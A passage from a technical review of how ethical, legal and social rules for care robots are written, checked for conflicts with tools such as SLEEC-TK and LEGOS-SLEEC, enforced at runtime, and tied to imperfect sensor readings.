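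Testing whether the user is responsive is a clear improvement. It requires a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reaction. If the user does not react, the exception no longer applies and the robot has to call.

The shorter ban is harder to defend because it can conflict with R2 when the alarm sounds before the fall. If the alarm follows the fall, there is no conflict, because the ban ends at minute 1 and R2's deadline is never earlier than minute 2. But suppose the alarm sounds first, and 75 seconds later, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help. The ban then lasts until 2 minutes 15 seconds after the alarm, which is 15 seconds past R2's deadline. The robot can avoid this by calling as soon as the alarm sounds, but R2 does not require that.

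The shorter ban also applies to every fall, including the great majority that involve no fire. If a user slips, is unhurt and clearly tells the robot not to call, the ban now protects that refusal for one minute instead of four. After that, no rule stops the robot from calling, even though nothing has changed. This conflicts with medical ethics, in which an adult's refusal does not lapse just because a minute has passed.

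The shorter ban does have one merit, which is that a user who changes their mind can get help sooner. In the York language, the software reads a rule's conditions once, when the trigger occurs, so a later change of mind doesn't end the ban early. A user who refused help and changed their mind after 30 seconds would have had to wait another three and a half minutes under the original rule, compared with 30 seconds under the repaired rule.

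The team could instead have kept the four-minute ban but lifted it whenever the smoke alarm is sounding. The user would then lose protection only when a fire adds a second danger, often to neighbours as well. But the software reads the conditions only once, so an exemption written into R3 would work only if the alarm was already sounding when the user fell. It would not help in the case on the timeline, where the alarm starts a minute later.

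A better repair would combine the two ideas. The ban could last one minute and renew each time the user refuses again, provided that no smoke alarm is sounding. If an alarm sounded, the ban would end within a minute, leaving the robot at least another minute to call. In an ordinary fall, the ban would last as long as the user kept refusing, and the robot would soon notice if the user changed their mind or lost consciousness. However, the robot would question someone on the floor every minute.

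ALMI's running software gives the smoke alarm priority, so the robot can call during a fire however long the ban lasts. The shorter ban therefore gives users three minutes less protection without making them any safer from fire.

A program that only checks for conflicts cannot detect this loss. Deleting either R2 or R3's exception would also remove the conflict. Consistent rules can still strike a poor balance between well-being and autonomy, so someone has to compare what the user would lose under each possible repair.

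### Comparing rules in pairs

Researchers have developed two main methods for finding such faults automatically. The older one uses CSP (communicating sequential processes), a mathematical language that describes a system by the sequences of events it can go through. A timed version, tock-CSP, adds an event named "tock" that marks the passing of one unit of time.

*Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents SLEEC-TK, software that applies this method. It translates each rule into a process that waits for the trigger, reads the conditions and then allows only events that satisfy the response. To compare two rules, the software runs their processes side by side, so that an event mentioned in both rules can happen only when both processes allow it. FDR, a model checker, then explores every state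 the pair can reach and looks for deadlocks, which are states where the rules allow nothing to happen next.

Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues (2023), in *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents*, give a small example. One rule has the robot open the curtains within three seconds of a request. Another forbids this if the user is undressed. FDR returns the following sequence, in which each tock is one second:

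```
OpenCurtainsRequested → userUndressed.true → tock → tock → tock
```

After the third tock, the first rule allows no more time to pass until the curtains open, but the second rule prevents them from opening.

A pair of rules can also reach a state in which time passes but nothing else may happen. In an example from Getir Yaman and colleagues, the firefighting drone's battery runs low near a person. One rule requires the drone to fly home, and another requires it to sound an alarm. Each rule mentions both actions, so it blocks the other action until the one it requires has happened. FDR therefore reports a conflict, although a real drone could do both. People still have to judge whether the two responses are incompatible in practice.

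The same method finds redundant rules. If one rule requires dressing to finish and another requires it to finish within two minutes, the first adds nothing. Redundant rules do no harm while the robot runs, but they can cause trouble if someone later changes one and forgets the other.

For their 2025 evaluation, Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts, mostly in law, ethics and psychology, to write rules for the drone and for a dressing robot. The researchers then added some rules of their own.

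| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at the start | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules after the repairs | 9 | 16 |

The experts confirmed that all 39 reports were genuine. But the dressing robot's conflicts arose mainly because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities. Finding such inconsistencies is useful, but much easier than finding a conflict between privacy and health that nobody had noticed.

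Checking the rules in pairs keeps each calculation small. The dressing robot's 21 rules form 210 possible pairs, but the software had to check only 49 of them, because rules with no events in common cannot interfere with each other. The checks still took up to 38 minutes on a powerful server. Making every deadline four times as long raised the time to more than five hours. With deadlines eight times as long, the search for redundant rules in the full set did not finish within six hours.

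Long deadlines are slow to check because the software counts in seconds and the conditions may change every second. R3's original ban takes 240 steps, and a rule about daily medication would take 86,400. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest counting in the largest unit that divides all the deadlines in a pair of rules. For R2 and the original R3, that unit is two minutes, so the ban would take two steps. Their software did not yet do this, and this method would help little with a pair that combines seconds and days.

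### Testing the whole set of rules

Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, developed the other method and a tool for it, LEGOS-SLEEC. They translate the rules into first-order logic, which can express that something is true of every event or of at least one. Each event becomes an object with a time attached. Measured in minutes, the relevant parts of ALMI's original rules are:

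```
R2:  for every alarm at time a, there is a call at some time c
     with a ≤ c ≤ a + 2
R3:  for every fall at time f without assent, there is no call
     at any time c with f ≤ c ≤ f + 4
```

A satisfiability checker searches for a timeline that makes all the formulas true. If a fall occurs at minute 0 and an alarm at minute 1, R2 requires a call between minutes 1 and 3, but R3 forbids one from minute 0 to minute 4. No timeline satisfies both rules, so the checker produces a proof of the contradiction. LEGOS-SLEEC traces this proof back to the rules and highlights the words that cause the conflict, so a lawyer or nurse can find the clashing clauses without reading the formulas.

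The tool looks for five types of fault. Feng and colleagues tried it on nine sets of rules, and the last column shows how many genuine faults of each type it found.

| Fault | Definition | Example | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | One rule opens the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids this for 40 minutes | 0 |
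| Situational conflict | Triggering the rule leads to a violation in some situations | The smoke alarm sounds one minute after a fallen user refuses help | 20 |
| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not allow any new behaviour | A 30-minute limit for opening the curtains, when other rules already ensure that they open within 20 | 8 |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that the stakeholders want to prevent | The robot calls for help two minutes after a responsive user refused | 38 |
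| Over-restrictiveness | The rules forbid something that the robot must be able to do | The robot must stay with a fallen user for 30 minutes, but the rules make it leave after 25 at the latest | 2 |

In the example of over-restrictiveness, two rules that look harmless combine to make the robot leave the user within 25 minutes of a fall. One requires it to call support within 10 minutes of the fall, and the other requires it to leave within 15 minutes of the call.

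Testing the whole set of rules together can catch redundancies that a program comparing rules in pairs would miss. In the redundancy example, one rule requires the robot to signal as soon as a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, and another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. Together, these two rules make a third rule, the 30-minute limit, unnecessary, but neither does so alone.

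Before the tool can test whether the rules are insufficient or over-restrictive, someone must write down the concerns (behaviour the rules should prevent) and the purposes (behaviour the rules must allow). R3, for example, leaves an unconscious user without help, but it does not contradict itself. The tool can detect this fault only if someone has stated that the robot must be able to call for help for such a user.

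A team can use the same feature to find some rules that balance well-being poorly against other principles. If ALMI's designers had listed "the robot calls within four minutes although a responsive user refused" as a concern, LEGOS-SLEEC would have reported that the repaired R3 allows it. The designers could then have decided whether to accept that behavior.

Situational conflicts are the hardest to find because the checker has to find a history after which every possible continuation breaks a rule. Feng and colleagues use a shortcut. Each rule requires or forbids an action over an unbroken stretch of time, so their tool looks for cases in which bans cover all the time left for a required action, as on the ALMI timeline. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss conflicts in which no ban directly blocks the required action.

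*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* recommends fixing conflicts first, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and redundancy last. If two rules conflict in some situation, no permitted timeline contains that situation, so the tool wrongly treats every concern about it as prevented. For example, a team might list the concern that nobody calls for a fallen user during a fire. With the original R2 and R3, the tool would find no permitted timeline in which the alarm sounds one minute after a refusal and nobody calls. The concern would seem to be prevented in that case, but only because the rules allow no behaviour at all.

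### What the whole-set test found

The nine sets contained 233 rules, for systems ranging from ALMI and the dressing robot to self-driving cars and a drone that detects tree diseases. The people who wrote them included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and several engineers. The results for each fault type add up to 68 genuine faults, although the abstract gives 62. There were also six false alarms, all reports of insufficiency caused by concerns that people had worded too generally. Checking each set took 20 to 46 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

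This is much faster than the pairwise method, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different rules and slightly different definitions of a fault. The pairwise method has the advantage that its translation of the rules can later be used to check a robot's design.

| | ALMI | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 39 | 31 |
| "Unless" clauses | 8 | 39 |
| Situational conflicts | 3 | 1 |
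| Insufficiencies | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms | 1 | 3 |
| Running time | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |

The rule writers had reviewed their rules by hand and agreed on them before the test, which probably explains why no vacuous conflicts remained. They had missed the 20 situational conflicts, each of which involved two or three rules and arose only under a particular combination of circumstances. People reading through dozens of rules easily overlook such combinations. This is good evidence that the tool can find conflicts that careful reading misses. It is weaker evidence of how well outsiders could use the tool, because the rule writers also co-authored the study, although they worked separately from the tool's developers.

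More than half of the genuine faults were insufficiencies, and these needed the most discussion. In one case, the participants debated whether it was bad that patients could disconnect the sensors that track their health. LEGOS-SLEEC can show that the rules allow this, but the team has to judge whether it is a dangerous gap or proper respect for the patient's choice. The team faced the same question about well-being and autonomy when it wrote the rules.

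Participants added a rule in 60% of the repairs, refined an existing rule in 23%, removed one in 10% and merged rules in 7%. Rule sets therefore tend to grow during debugging, and each new rule can conflict with the old ones, so the team has to rerun the test after every round. Participants estimated that the tool would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review. They also wanted the tool to suggest repairs, which it did not do.

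### What language models add

Both methods treat the names of a robot's capabilities as meaningless labels. Suppose that when the battery is low, one rule makes the robot mute its notifications and another makes it send the user a warning. A person would easily see the conflict, but the software can't detect it because the labels don't show that a muted robot cannot deliver a warning.

*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* used GPT-4 to supply this missing knowledge. The model's task was to identify pairs of events that cannot happen together, events that must happen in a certain order, and conditions that imply or exclude each other. The prompt required a reason before each answer, which seemed to make the answers more consistent. A program then removed suggestions that contradicted one another, and people reviewed the rest.

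GPT-4 suggested 103 relations for the same nine sets of rules, and the reviewers accepted 53. With these relations added, LEGOS-SLEEC found 13 further faults, including six vacuous conflicts. Nine of the 13 were in the rules for a hospital triage system. For ALMI, the reviewers accepted five of seven suggestions, but these revealed no new faults. For the dressing robot, the model suggested nothing. The high share of wrong suggestions reflects the use of a model from early 2024, and current models would probably do better. Human review would still be necessary, since a wrong relation can create a false conflict or hide a real one.

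The same researchers ran a small experiment on writing rules from scratch. A lawyer and a doctor wrote rules for Casper, a robot that supports people with dementia at home. They worked systematically through the robot's capabilities and the relevant principles, but had no automatic checks. The software later found 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies in their 57 rules. A philosopher and a psychologist, who used the checks while writing rules for the same robot, wrote 26 rules with no conflicts or redundancies.

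The two pairs had different expertise, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference was due to the checks. It suggests that a thorough search for rules produces more than people can compare by hand. Writing rules with the checks also took at least twice as long as writing them without. The people who had worked without the checks later regretted not testing whether their rules were sufficient.

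A language model can also explain faults. FDR reports a conflict as a bare list of events and tocks, which is hard for most ethicists or carers to understand. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which passes this list to a language model, together with the rules and a description of the robot. The model describes the scenario in plain language, names the rules involved and suggests two repairs.

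Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tested the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to repair four deliberate faults in one set of rules with the tool, and then 25 minutes to repair four in another set without it.

| | Faults repaired | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, with the tool | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ALMI, without it | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| Forest drone, with the tool | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
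| Forest drone, without it | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |

Both groups used the tool first and then worked without it, so practice alone cannot explain why they did better with it. Tiredness might explain part of the difference, and two groups are too few for a firm conclusion. Participants found the explanations helpful, although some of the suggested rules contained syntax errors.

The study measured how quickly people removed the faults, but not whether their new rules were good. The easiest way to end a conflict is often to weaken one of the rules, and a tired group may accept a ready-made suggestion to shorten ALMI's ban just because it removes the conflict. A safer tool would show what the user loses with each suggested repair, for example that a refusal would be protected for three minutes less.

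### Checking a robot's design against the rules

Engineers can check whether the robot's software would break the rules before they build the robot. They draw its behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. Boxes represent states, such as fetching ingredients, and arrows represent the events that move the robot from one state to another. Software translates the diagram into tock-CSP so that FDR can compare it directly with a rule.

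FDR checks every sequence of events that the design can produce. It leaves out events that do not appear in the rule and tests whether the rule permits the remaining sequence with the same timing. If not, FDR returns the sequence as a counterexample.

For the ALMI design that put finishing the current task first, the counterexample from Calinescu and colleagues shows where the time went:

| Minutes after the fall | Event |
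|---|---|
| 0 | The robot detects the user on the floor but continues fetching ingredients |
| 3 | It abandons the fetching |
| 5 | It establishes that the user assents, and calls emergency support |

R3 required the call by minute 4. The sequence also shows a second delay, of two minutes, between the end of the fetching and the call. If the engineers only shortened the first delay from three minutes to two, the robot would meet the deadline with no time to spare. They would do better to interrupt the fetching immediately.

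Getir Yaman and colleagues found a less obvious conflict between two requirements for the dressing robot. If somebody abandons the dressing, the robot has two minutes to get the user's agreement to try again. Otherwise, it calls support if the user assents. The formal version of this rule forbids any call to support during those two minutes, but the engineers had also decided that after a fall, the robot must complete a call to support within one minute if the user agreed.

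FDR found a sequence in which the user falls and agrees to a call, the robot begins calling, and then somebody abandons the dressing. The robot has to complete the call within a minute, but the rule about dressing forbids it from doing so for two minutes. An expert judged the one-minute limit too strict, and the proposed solution was to relax it.

That makes the design consistent, but an injured person who wants help has to wait longer because of a rule about dressing. The rule was meant to give the user time to decide about dressing, and a call about a fall does not interfere with that. The team could instead have defined separate calls for dressing and for falls, and applied the two-minute wait only to the dressing call.

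These checks took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for the dressing robot. FDR can check a rule only if the design includes every event in the rule, so it could check only two of the drone's nine final rules and five of the dressing robot's 16. Many of the others relied on capabilities that the experts had imagined for future versions of the robots.

Even for the rules it covers, a successful check applies only to the diagram, not to the physical robot. The diagram represents the detection of a fall as an event without modelling how the camera detects it, so a design can pass every check and still fail a user whose fall the camera misses.

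## How are the rules enforced while the robot is running?

An enforcer monitors the robot while it runs and overrides its planned action when a rule requires a different one. This is needed because a design check cannot stop the finished robot from breaking a rule. The robot's program may differ from the diagram that engineers checked, or someone may later update the planner without repeating the check.

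### Earlier governors and ethical layers

The idea came from military robotics. In 2009 the American roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed an "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. It checked each lethal action proposed by a robot's control software against constraints drawn from the laws of war, and suppressed any action that violated them.

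*An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* (Shim and Arkin, 2015) adapts the governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can leave the face expressionless, so carers may misread what a patient feels. The robot observes sessions between patient and carer and intervenes under six rules. Five apply when the patient yells, swears, interrupts, falls silent or leaves early, and the sixth applies when either person is at risk. If several rules apply at once, the robot follows an order of priority that puts safety first, as an occupational therapy expert advised.

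The robot is meant to protect the dignity of both the patient and the carer, but five of its six rules concern only the patient's behaviour. If a carer shouts at a patient, no rule applies unless the software classifies shouting as a safety risk. The rules about anger also draw on a manual for treating substance abuse, which is an odd source for Parkinson's care. After the expert warned that the robot's remarks should not blame patients, Shim and Arkin revised them. In *Intervening Ethical Governor*, Shim describes a later study in which people aged 60 or older watched videos of the interventions and commented on whether they were appropriate.

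Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and his colleagues developed a "consequence engine" that simulates each action the robot could take next, estimates the results for the robot and for people nearby, and uses these estimates to choose one. In experiments, other robots stood in for people in danger. When two of them needed rescuing at once, the robot sometimes switched back and forth between them and reached neither in time.

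Bremner, Dennis and colleagues extended this work in their 2019 paper *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They argue that an ethical layer must be able to start actions itself, because a robot that only vetoes bad plans may stand by while someone comes to harm. Their layer includes a planner that proposes new actions, a recorder that logs each decision, and a module that chooses between actions using explicit logical rules.

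Bremner and colleagues used a model checker to prove that this module obeys Asimov's three laws, which they chose as a familiar example and not as a workable code of ethics. They point out that such a proof can show that a robot acts for the right reasons, but not that it always does the right thing. If the robot wrongly believes that nobody is in danger, it can follow every law and still let someone get hurt.

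Enforcers for SLEEC rules also use a separate layer and explicit rules, but they do not predict what an action would lead to. They only look up what the rules require under the current conditions. This makes their behaviour easier to predict but leaves it entirely to the people who write the rules to anticipate consequences.

### From sensor data to a task

De Sanctis and her co-authors call their enforcer SLEEC@run.time. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, divide it into three parts that run alongside the robot's own program:

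1. The monitor collects data from the robot's sensors and turns them into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the patient is not exercising".
2. The rule evaluator applies the rules to these conditions and computes the robot's obligations.
3. The executor translates each obligation into tasks that the robot can perform, and sends them to the robot.

The rule evaluator runs an Abstract State Machine, a mathematical model of a computation that a computer can execute. The machine's state is a list of current values, such as the time of day and the room temperature. In each step, the machine tests all the rules against these values at once and marks the actions they require. Because the model is executable, the team runs the same version it checks for errors, which avoids the mistakes that rewriting it in between could introduce.

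The monitor starts a new step whenever a condition changes, so if a patient changes their mind, the robot can respond differently while it is still dealing with the original situation. This is not possible in the York language.

The enforcer sends tasks to the behaviour manager, the part of the robot's program that schedules what the robot does next, and does not control the motors itself. These tasks replace the ones already planned, but the robot must first reach a stable point at which it can safely switch tasks. For example, a robot carrying a tray might have to put it down before it closes a door.

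This override could cause harm when a patient has a severe physical problem, because De Sanctis and colleagues leave such problems to the robot's main program. Suppose a patient stops exercising early because of chest pain, and the main program plans to call a nurse. If the robot has not yet encouraged this patient, rule S2 requires encouragement, which could replace the call. De Sanctis and colleagues describe no exemption for emergency tasks, so whoever installs the enforcer would need to add one.

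### Asking to keep the door open

Rules S1, S1a and S1b, which cover the door at the start of a training session, show how the enforcer handles a changing situation. Suppose a patient is ready to exercise and wants the door closed for privacy, but the room is too warm at 27°C. The robot then has to ask before it leaves the door open.

The intended meaning of S1 seems to be:

```
ready, no wish for privacy                      → greet, start
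ready, wants privacy, room not too warm         → greet, close door, start
ready, wants privacy, too warm, not yet asked   → ask to keep door open
ready, wants privacy, too warm, already asked   → do nothing
```

S1a then covers a patient who agrees to leave the door open, and S1b covers one who does not. On this reading, the enforcer would produce the following behaviour:

| Latest change | Rule | Robot's response |
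|---|---|---|
| The patient is ready | S1 | Ask for permission to keep the door open |
| The robot has asked, and the patient is thinking | S1 | Do nothing |
| The patient agrees | S1a | Greet the patient and start the session with the door open |
| The patient refuses instead | S1b | Close the door and alert a nurse |
| After the refusal, the nurse cools the room to 25°C | S1 | Greet the patient and start the session with the door closed |

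In the last row, the enforcer tests S1 again when the temperature changes. The room is no longer too warm, so the patient gets both the exercise and the privacy without anyone having to write a special rule for this case.

However, the published wording of S1 does not produce this sequence. Under its last exception, the robot does nothing if it has *not* asked permission. Taken literally, this means the robot never asks. S1a and S1b apply only after the robot has asked, so they never apply either, and the patient's session never starts. The same wording appears in GSSI Robotics' *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems*, the page where the team shares its code and data. The "not" is almost certainly a mistake, but it remained in the rule set that the team published after its expert interviews.

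S1b applies when the patient "does not agree", which could mean that the patient has refused or is still thinking. If the software recorded only whether the patient had agreed, the robot would close the door and alert a nurse immediately after asking. The software needs a separate condition for "no answer yet" and a limit on how long to wait, which the rules do not set.

"Do nothing" may also fail to stop the robot from acting. In their example of a firefighting drone, De Sanctis and colleagues represent an empty response as a step that produces no obligation. If S1 works the same way, the enforcer gives no orders while the patient is thinking, and the robot's main program can still start the session. Likewise, under a rule that the robot does nothing when a tired patient prefers to exercise in silence, the enforcer would not add encouragement, but it would not block any that came from the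 main program. To make the robot wait or keep quiet, a team would have to define waiting or silence as an action that the enforcer can require.

### Respectful, critical and disregarding states

De Sanctis and colleagues describe the enforcer's purpose in terms of three regions of states, which cover the robot and its surroundings:

| Region | Meaning | How it relates to the rules |
|---|---|---|
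| Ethics-respectful | The robot's behaviour satisfies the ethical principles of the people it deals with | No rule's conditions hold |
| Ethics-critical | The behaviour may be unacceptable, but corrective actions can put it right | At least one rule's conditions hold, so the robot has an obligation |
| Ethics-disregarding | The behaviour is unacceptable, and the robot cannot return to an acceptable state | The robot has no rules, the rules leave something out, or the robot fails to carry out an obligation |

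The enforcer is supposed to return the robot from critical states to respectful ones. De Sanctis and colleagues call a system "ethics enforceable" if, after any change, some set of obligations would bring the robot back to a respectful state.

The names can mislead, because a state can be called critical when nothing is ethically wrong. For example, if a patient is ready to exercise, the room is cool and the patient does not mind an open door, the robot is in a critical state because S1 requires it to greet the patient and start the session.

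The enforcer can treat a state as respectful even when something is seriously wrong. For example, none of the nine rules covers a patient falling on the way to the bathroom, so if this happens, no rule's conditions hold and the enforcer treats the state as respectful. Under the table's last row, the state belongs in the disregarding region, because the rules leave out something important. The software cannot distinguish the two cases because no rule is triggered in either.

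De Sanctis and colleagues state that their definition of "respectful" assumes a complete set of rules for the people and the setting. No team can be sure its rules are complete, so the enforcer can only ensure that the robot receives the right orders in situations the rules cover. If the patient fell, they would have to rely on the main program or a member of staff.

Carrying out an obligation may not end a critical state. When the robot alerts a nurse about a patient's low blood sugar, the blood sugar stays low, so the condition in rule S5 still holds. The robot can return to a respectful state only after someone treats the patient. In a well-staffed rehabilitation centre this may take minutes, but a robot in a private home might have nobody to alert.

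### What the tests measured

De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 test cases for the rehabilitation robot, each with random values for the conditions in the rules and a list of the expected obligations. They ran the tests on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with limited computing power, connected over Wi-Fi to a workstation running the enforcer. A test program on the TurtleBot supplied the conditions in place of sensors and recorded the resulting tasks instead of moving the robot.

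The enforcer produced the expected obligations in all 750 cases, which is good evidence that the software executes the rules as written. Even the longest rules depend on only about four conditions, which can combine in 16 ways, so 750 random cases probably cover every clause several times.

However, the expected answers came from the same rules, so the tests could not reveal a bad rule. For example, S5 has the robot gently wake a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia instead of alerting a nurse, and a test would count that as a success.

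Each test also covered a single moment, not a sequence of events. The test program could set "permission asked" to true without the robot having asked anything, so S1a and S1b could pass every test even if S1, read literally, meant that a real robot would never reach them. Longer tests, in which the robot's own actions change the conditions, would be much better at exposing this kind of fault.

De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that the enforcer always brings the robot back to the respectful region. The tests support only the claim that it computes the right obligations, because no motor carried them out and no patient reacted to them. The perfect score therefore does not show whether the robot would recognise a patient in pain, or whether patients would exercise more or feel better treated.

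The robot received an obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after the simulated conditions changed, and the longest delay was 104 milliseconds. Computing the obligation from the rules took an average of 1.68 milliseconds. Handling data and passing messages between programs took most of the remaining time.

The enforcer's delay of a tenth of a second makes no practical difference when a robot closes a door or reminds someone to eat. But the measurement doesn't include the time the robot needs to recognise a situation, reach a stable point and carry out the task, each of which could easily take longer.

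To measure how the delay grows with the size of the rule set, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial sets and ran 50 tests on each. Each set had 10 to 60 rules, with 2 to 20 clauses per rule, counting the default and each exception as a clause. The model's running time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled the time.

This growth is unlikely to matter for a single robot. The rehabilitation robot has nine rules with 23 clauses. The largest published set that De Sanctis and colleagues considered, for a self-driving car, has 39 rules with about 58 clauses, and the model took about 15 milliseconds to run an artificial set of similar size. With around 300 clauses, it took up to 300 milliseconds. If that trend continued, 1,200 clauses would take several seconds, too slow for some emergencies, but a rule set would become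 hard for people to review long before it reached that size.

De Sanctis and colleagues also connected the enforcer to the humanoid robot ARI and demonstrated rule S2. Photographs on GSSI Robotics' page show ARI displaying jumping jacks and push-ups, offering a choice of how to continue, and suspending the session. This shows that the enforcer can direct a real humanoid, although ARI did not have to close a door or wake anyone.

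The ARI prototype did not implement time limits on obligations, even though the model can express them. Without a timer for the five-minute limit in S5, a robot could keep trying to wake an unconscious patient and never call anyone. De Sanctis and colleagues plan to add time limits using the timing tools in the robot's existing software.

### Building the exceptions into the program

Casadei and colleagues instead put the exceptions inside the robot's program. Their method, CO-SLEEC, uses context-oriented programming, in which a function has several versions and the current situation determines which one runs.

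For the curtain rule, a developer writes a basic function that opens the curtains and a separate version for each exception. While the robot runs, one program tracks the situation and another switches the versions on and off. When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it runs the version that is switched on, or the basic function if none is. Casadei and colleagues have implemented the method for ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, but report no tests of it.

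| | Separate enforcer | CO-SLEEC |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule | The team uploads a new model while the robot runs | A developer must write new code for each new response |
| Reliance on the programmer | The programmer connects sensor data to conditions, and obligations to tasks | The programmer also writes every response and must call the right function wherever a rule applies |
| If the layer fails | The main program continues without the rules | The basic function runs if no exception is switched on |

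The separate enforcer is easier to change when a new rule uses conditions and actions that the robot already has. If patients find 26°C too hot for exercise, the team can lower the threshold to 24°C and upload the revised model without changing the rest of the robot's software. The advantage shrinks if the team wants the robot to switch on a fan instead of asking about the door. A programmer would then have to connect the fan to the executor, much as a CO-SLEEC developer would have to write a new version of the function.

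Because the rules are easy to change, a hurried care home might upload revised ones without repeating the formal analysis that De Sanctis and colleagues propose. The home would also need to control who can upload a model, since anyone with that access can change how the robot treats every patient.

CO-SLEEC depends more on the programmer's discipline than a separate enforcer does. Suppose one developer writes the function for spoken requests with all its exceptions, and another later adds a touch-screen button that operates the curtain motor directly. The button would bypass the exceptions and open the curtains even when the user is undressed. A separate enforcer could still intervene if its monitor registered the button press as a request.

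With CO-SLEEC, on the other hand, the robot selects the right version of a function before it acts, so the wrong action never begins. A separate enforcer sends its order a fraction of a second after the conditions change, and by then the main program may already have responded. Curtains move slowly enough for the robot to stop and close them again, but it cannot take back a patient's records once it has sent them to an unauthorised person. For irreversible actions like this, the main program should wait for the enforcer's answer before acting.

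Developers could combine the two methods by building the exceptions for irreversible actions into the program and leaving the rest to an enforcer that they can update. Some rules would then exist in both places, and developers could easily change one copy without updating the other.

### If the enforcer stops working

De Sanctis and colleagues describe no fallback for when the enforcer crashes or loses its connection. In their tests, the enforcer ran on a separate computer and depended on Wi-Fi. If the connection failed in a similar installation, the robot's main program could keep running without the rules. A patient who had asked for privacy might then exercise with the door open, and neither the patient nor the staff would necessarily know why.

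With CO-SLEEC, the effect of a failure depends on what fails. If no exception is switched on, the robot runs the basic function and opens the curtains even if the user is undressed. If the software that tracks the situation stops while an exception is switched on, the exception might stay on, and the robot could keep refusing to open the curtains after the user has got dressed.

Teams can reduce the harm by choosing a default that is acceptable when nothing else works. The curtain rule could keep the curtains closed by default and have the robot open them only if it has established that the user is dressed or highly distressed. A failure would then leave the user's privacy protected, but a user who could not reach the curtains would have to sit in the dark until someone came. Rules are usually written the other way, with a default that serves the principle that normally prevails.

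Running the enforcer on the robot itself would remove the dependence on Wi-Fi. This looks feasible, since De Sanctis and colleagues also ran 250 test cases with all the software on a 2020 laptop and found little delay. The enforcer could also send the main program a regular signal to confirm that the enforcer is working. If the signal stopped, the robot would switch to a restricted mode and alert the staff.

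Many support robots should keep some functions running in restricted mode rather than shut down completely. The rehabilitation robot could safely suspend an exercise session, but it should still alert a nurse when a patient's blood sugar is dangerously low. A robot in a private home may be the user's only means of getting help, so it should be able to make emergency calls independently of the enforcer.

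## Can a robot tell when an exception applies?

An enforcer can apply a rule correctly only if its information about the situation is accurate. In the tests of the rehabilitation robot, a program supplied this information directly. In a real home, the robot has to work out from its sensors whether someone is undressed, upset or lying on the floor, and misreading the situation can trigger the wrong exception.

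### From a sensor reading to a yes or no

In Troquard and colleagues' formula, each condition is either true or false, but the robot has to determine which using equipment that can fail.

| Condition | How a robot can sense it | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Undressed | Camera images, or a record of the garments it has put on the user | A blanket looks like clothing |
| Highly distressed | Face, voice, movement, heart rate, skin conductance | Exercise raises the heart rate of a calm user |
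| Assents | Speech recognition, a button or a touch screen | The robot mishears the answer |
| On the floor | Depth camera, radar, heat sensor or wearable device | A slow slide from a chair looks like sitting down |
| Responsive | A question, then a wait for speech or movement | A sleeping or deaf user does not answer |

Most detectors produce a score, such as a 70% probability that the user is highly distressed. An engineer chooses the threshold above which the robot treats the condition as true. A lower threshold raises sensitivity, the share of real cases that the detector finds. It also lowers specificity, the share of other cases that the detector correctly rules out.

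The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an undressed user asks for open curtains, and *p* is the probability that this user is highly distressed. Let *E* be the harm of exposing a calm user and *R* the harm of refusing a distressed one. Opening the curtains then does less expected harm when:

```
p × R > (1 − p) × E,   which means   p > E / (E + R)
```

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If refusing a distressed user is four times as bad as exposing a calm one, the threshold falls to 20%, and if exposing a calm user is four times as bad, it rises to 80%. An engineer who keeps the default of 50% is therefore treating the harms as equal, perhaps without noticing, even if the stakeholders who wrote the rule thought otherwise.

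Some engineers state openly which error they consider worse. *Exploring the Feasibility of Fall Detection Using Bluetooth Low Energy Channel Sounding* uses sensitivity as its main measure because missing a fall is worse than raising an occasional false alarm. That is reasonable for falls, but the same preference in a distress detector would cause more false alarms that expose undressed users.

### Why most alarms can be false

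In an illustrative example, users ask a robot to open the curtains 1,000 times, and 10 of these requests come from someone who is highly distressed. The robot's distress detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

| | Detector reports distress | Detector reports no distress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly distressed | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Not highly distressed | About 50 | About 940 | 990 |

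The detector raises about 59 alarms, and about 50 of them (85%) are false. It makes few mistakes per request, but calm users make 99 times as many requests as distressed ones.

Mistaking a calm user for a distressed one does no harm if the user is dressed, because the robot would open the curtains anyway. If the user is undressed, the mistake exposes someone whose privacy the rule should have protected. If one request in five came from an undressed user, the robot would wrongly expose about five people for every distressed person it helped.

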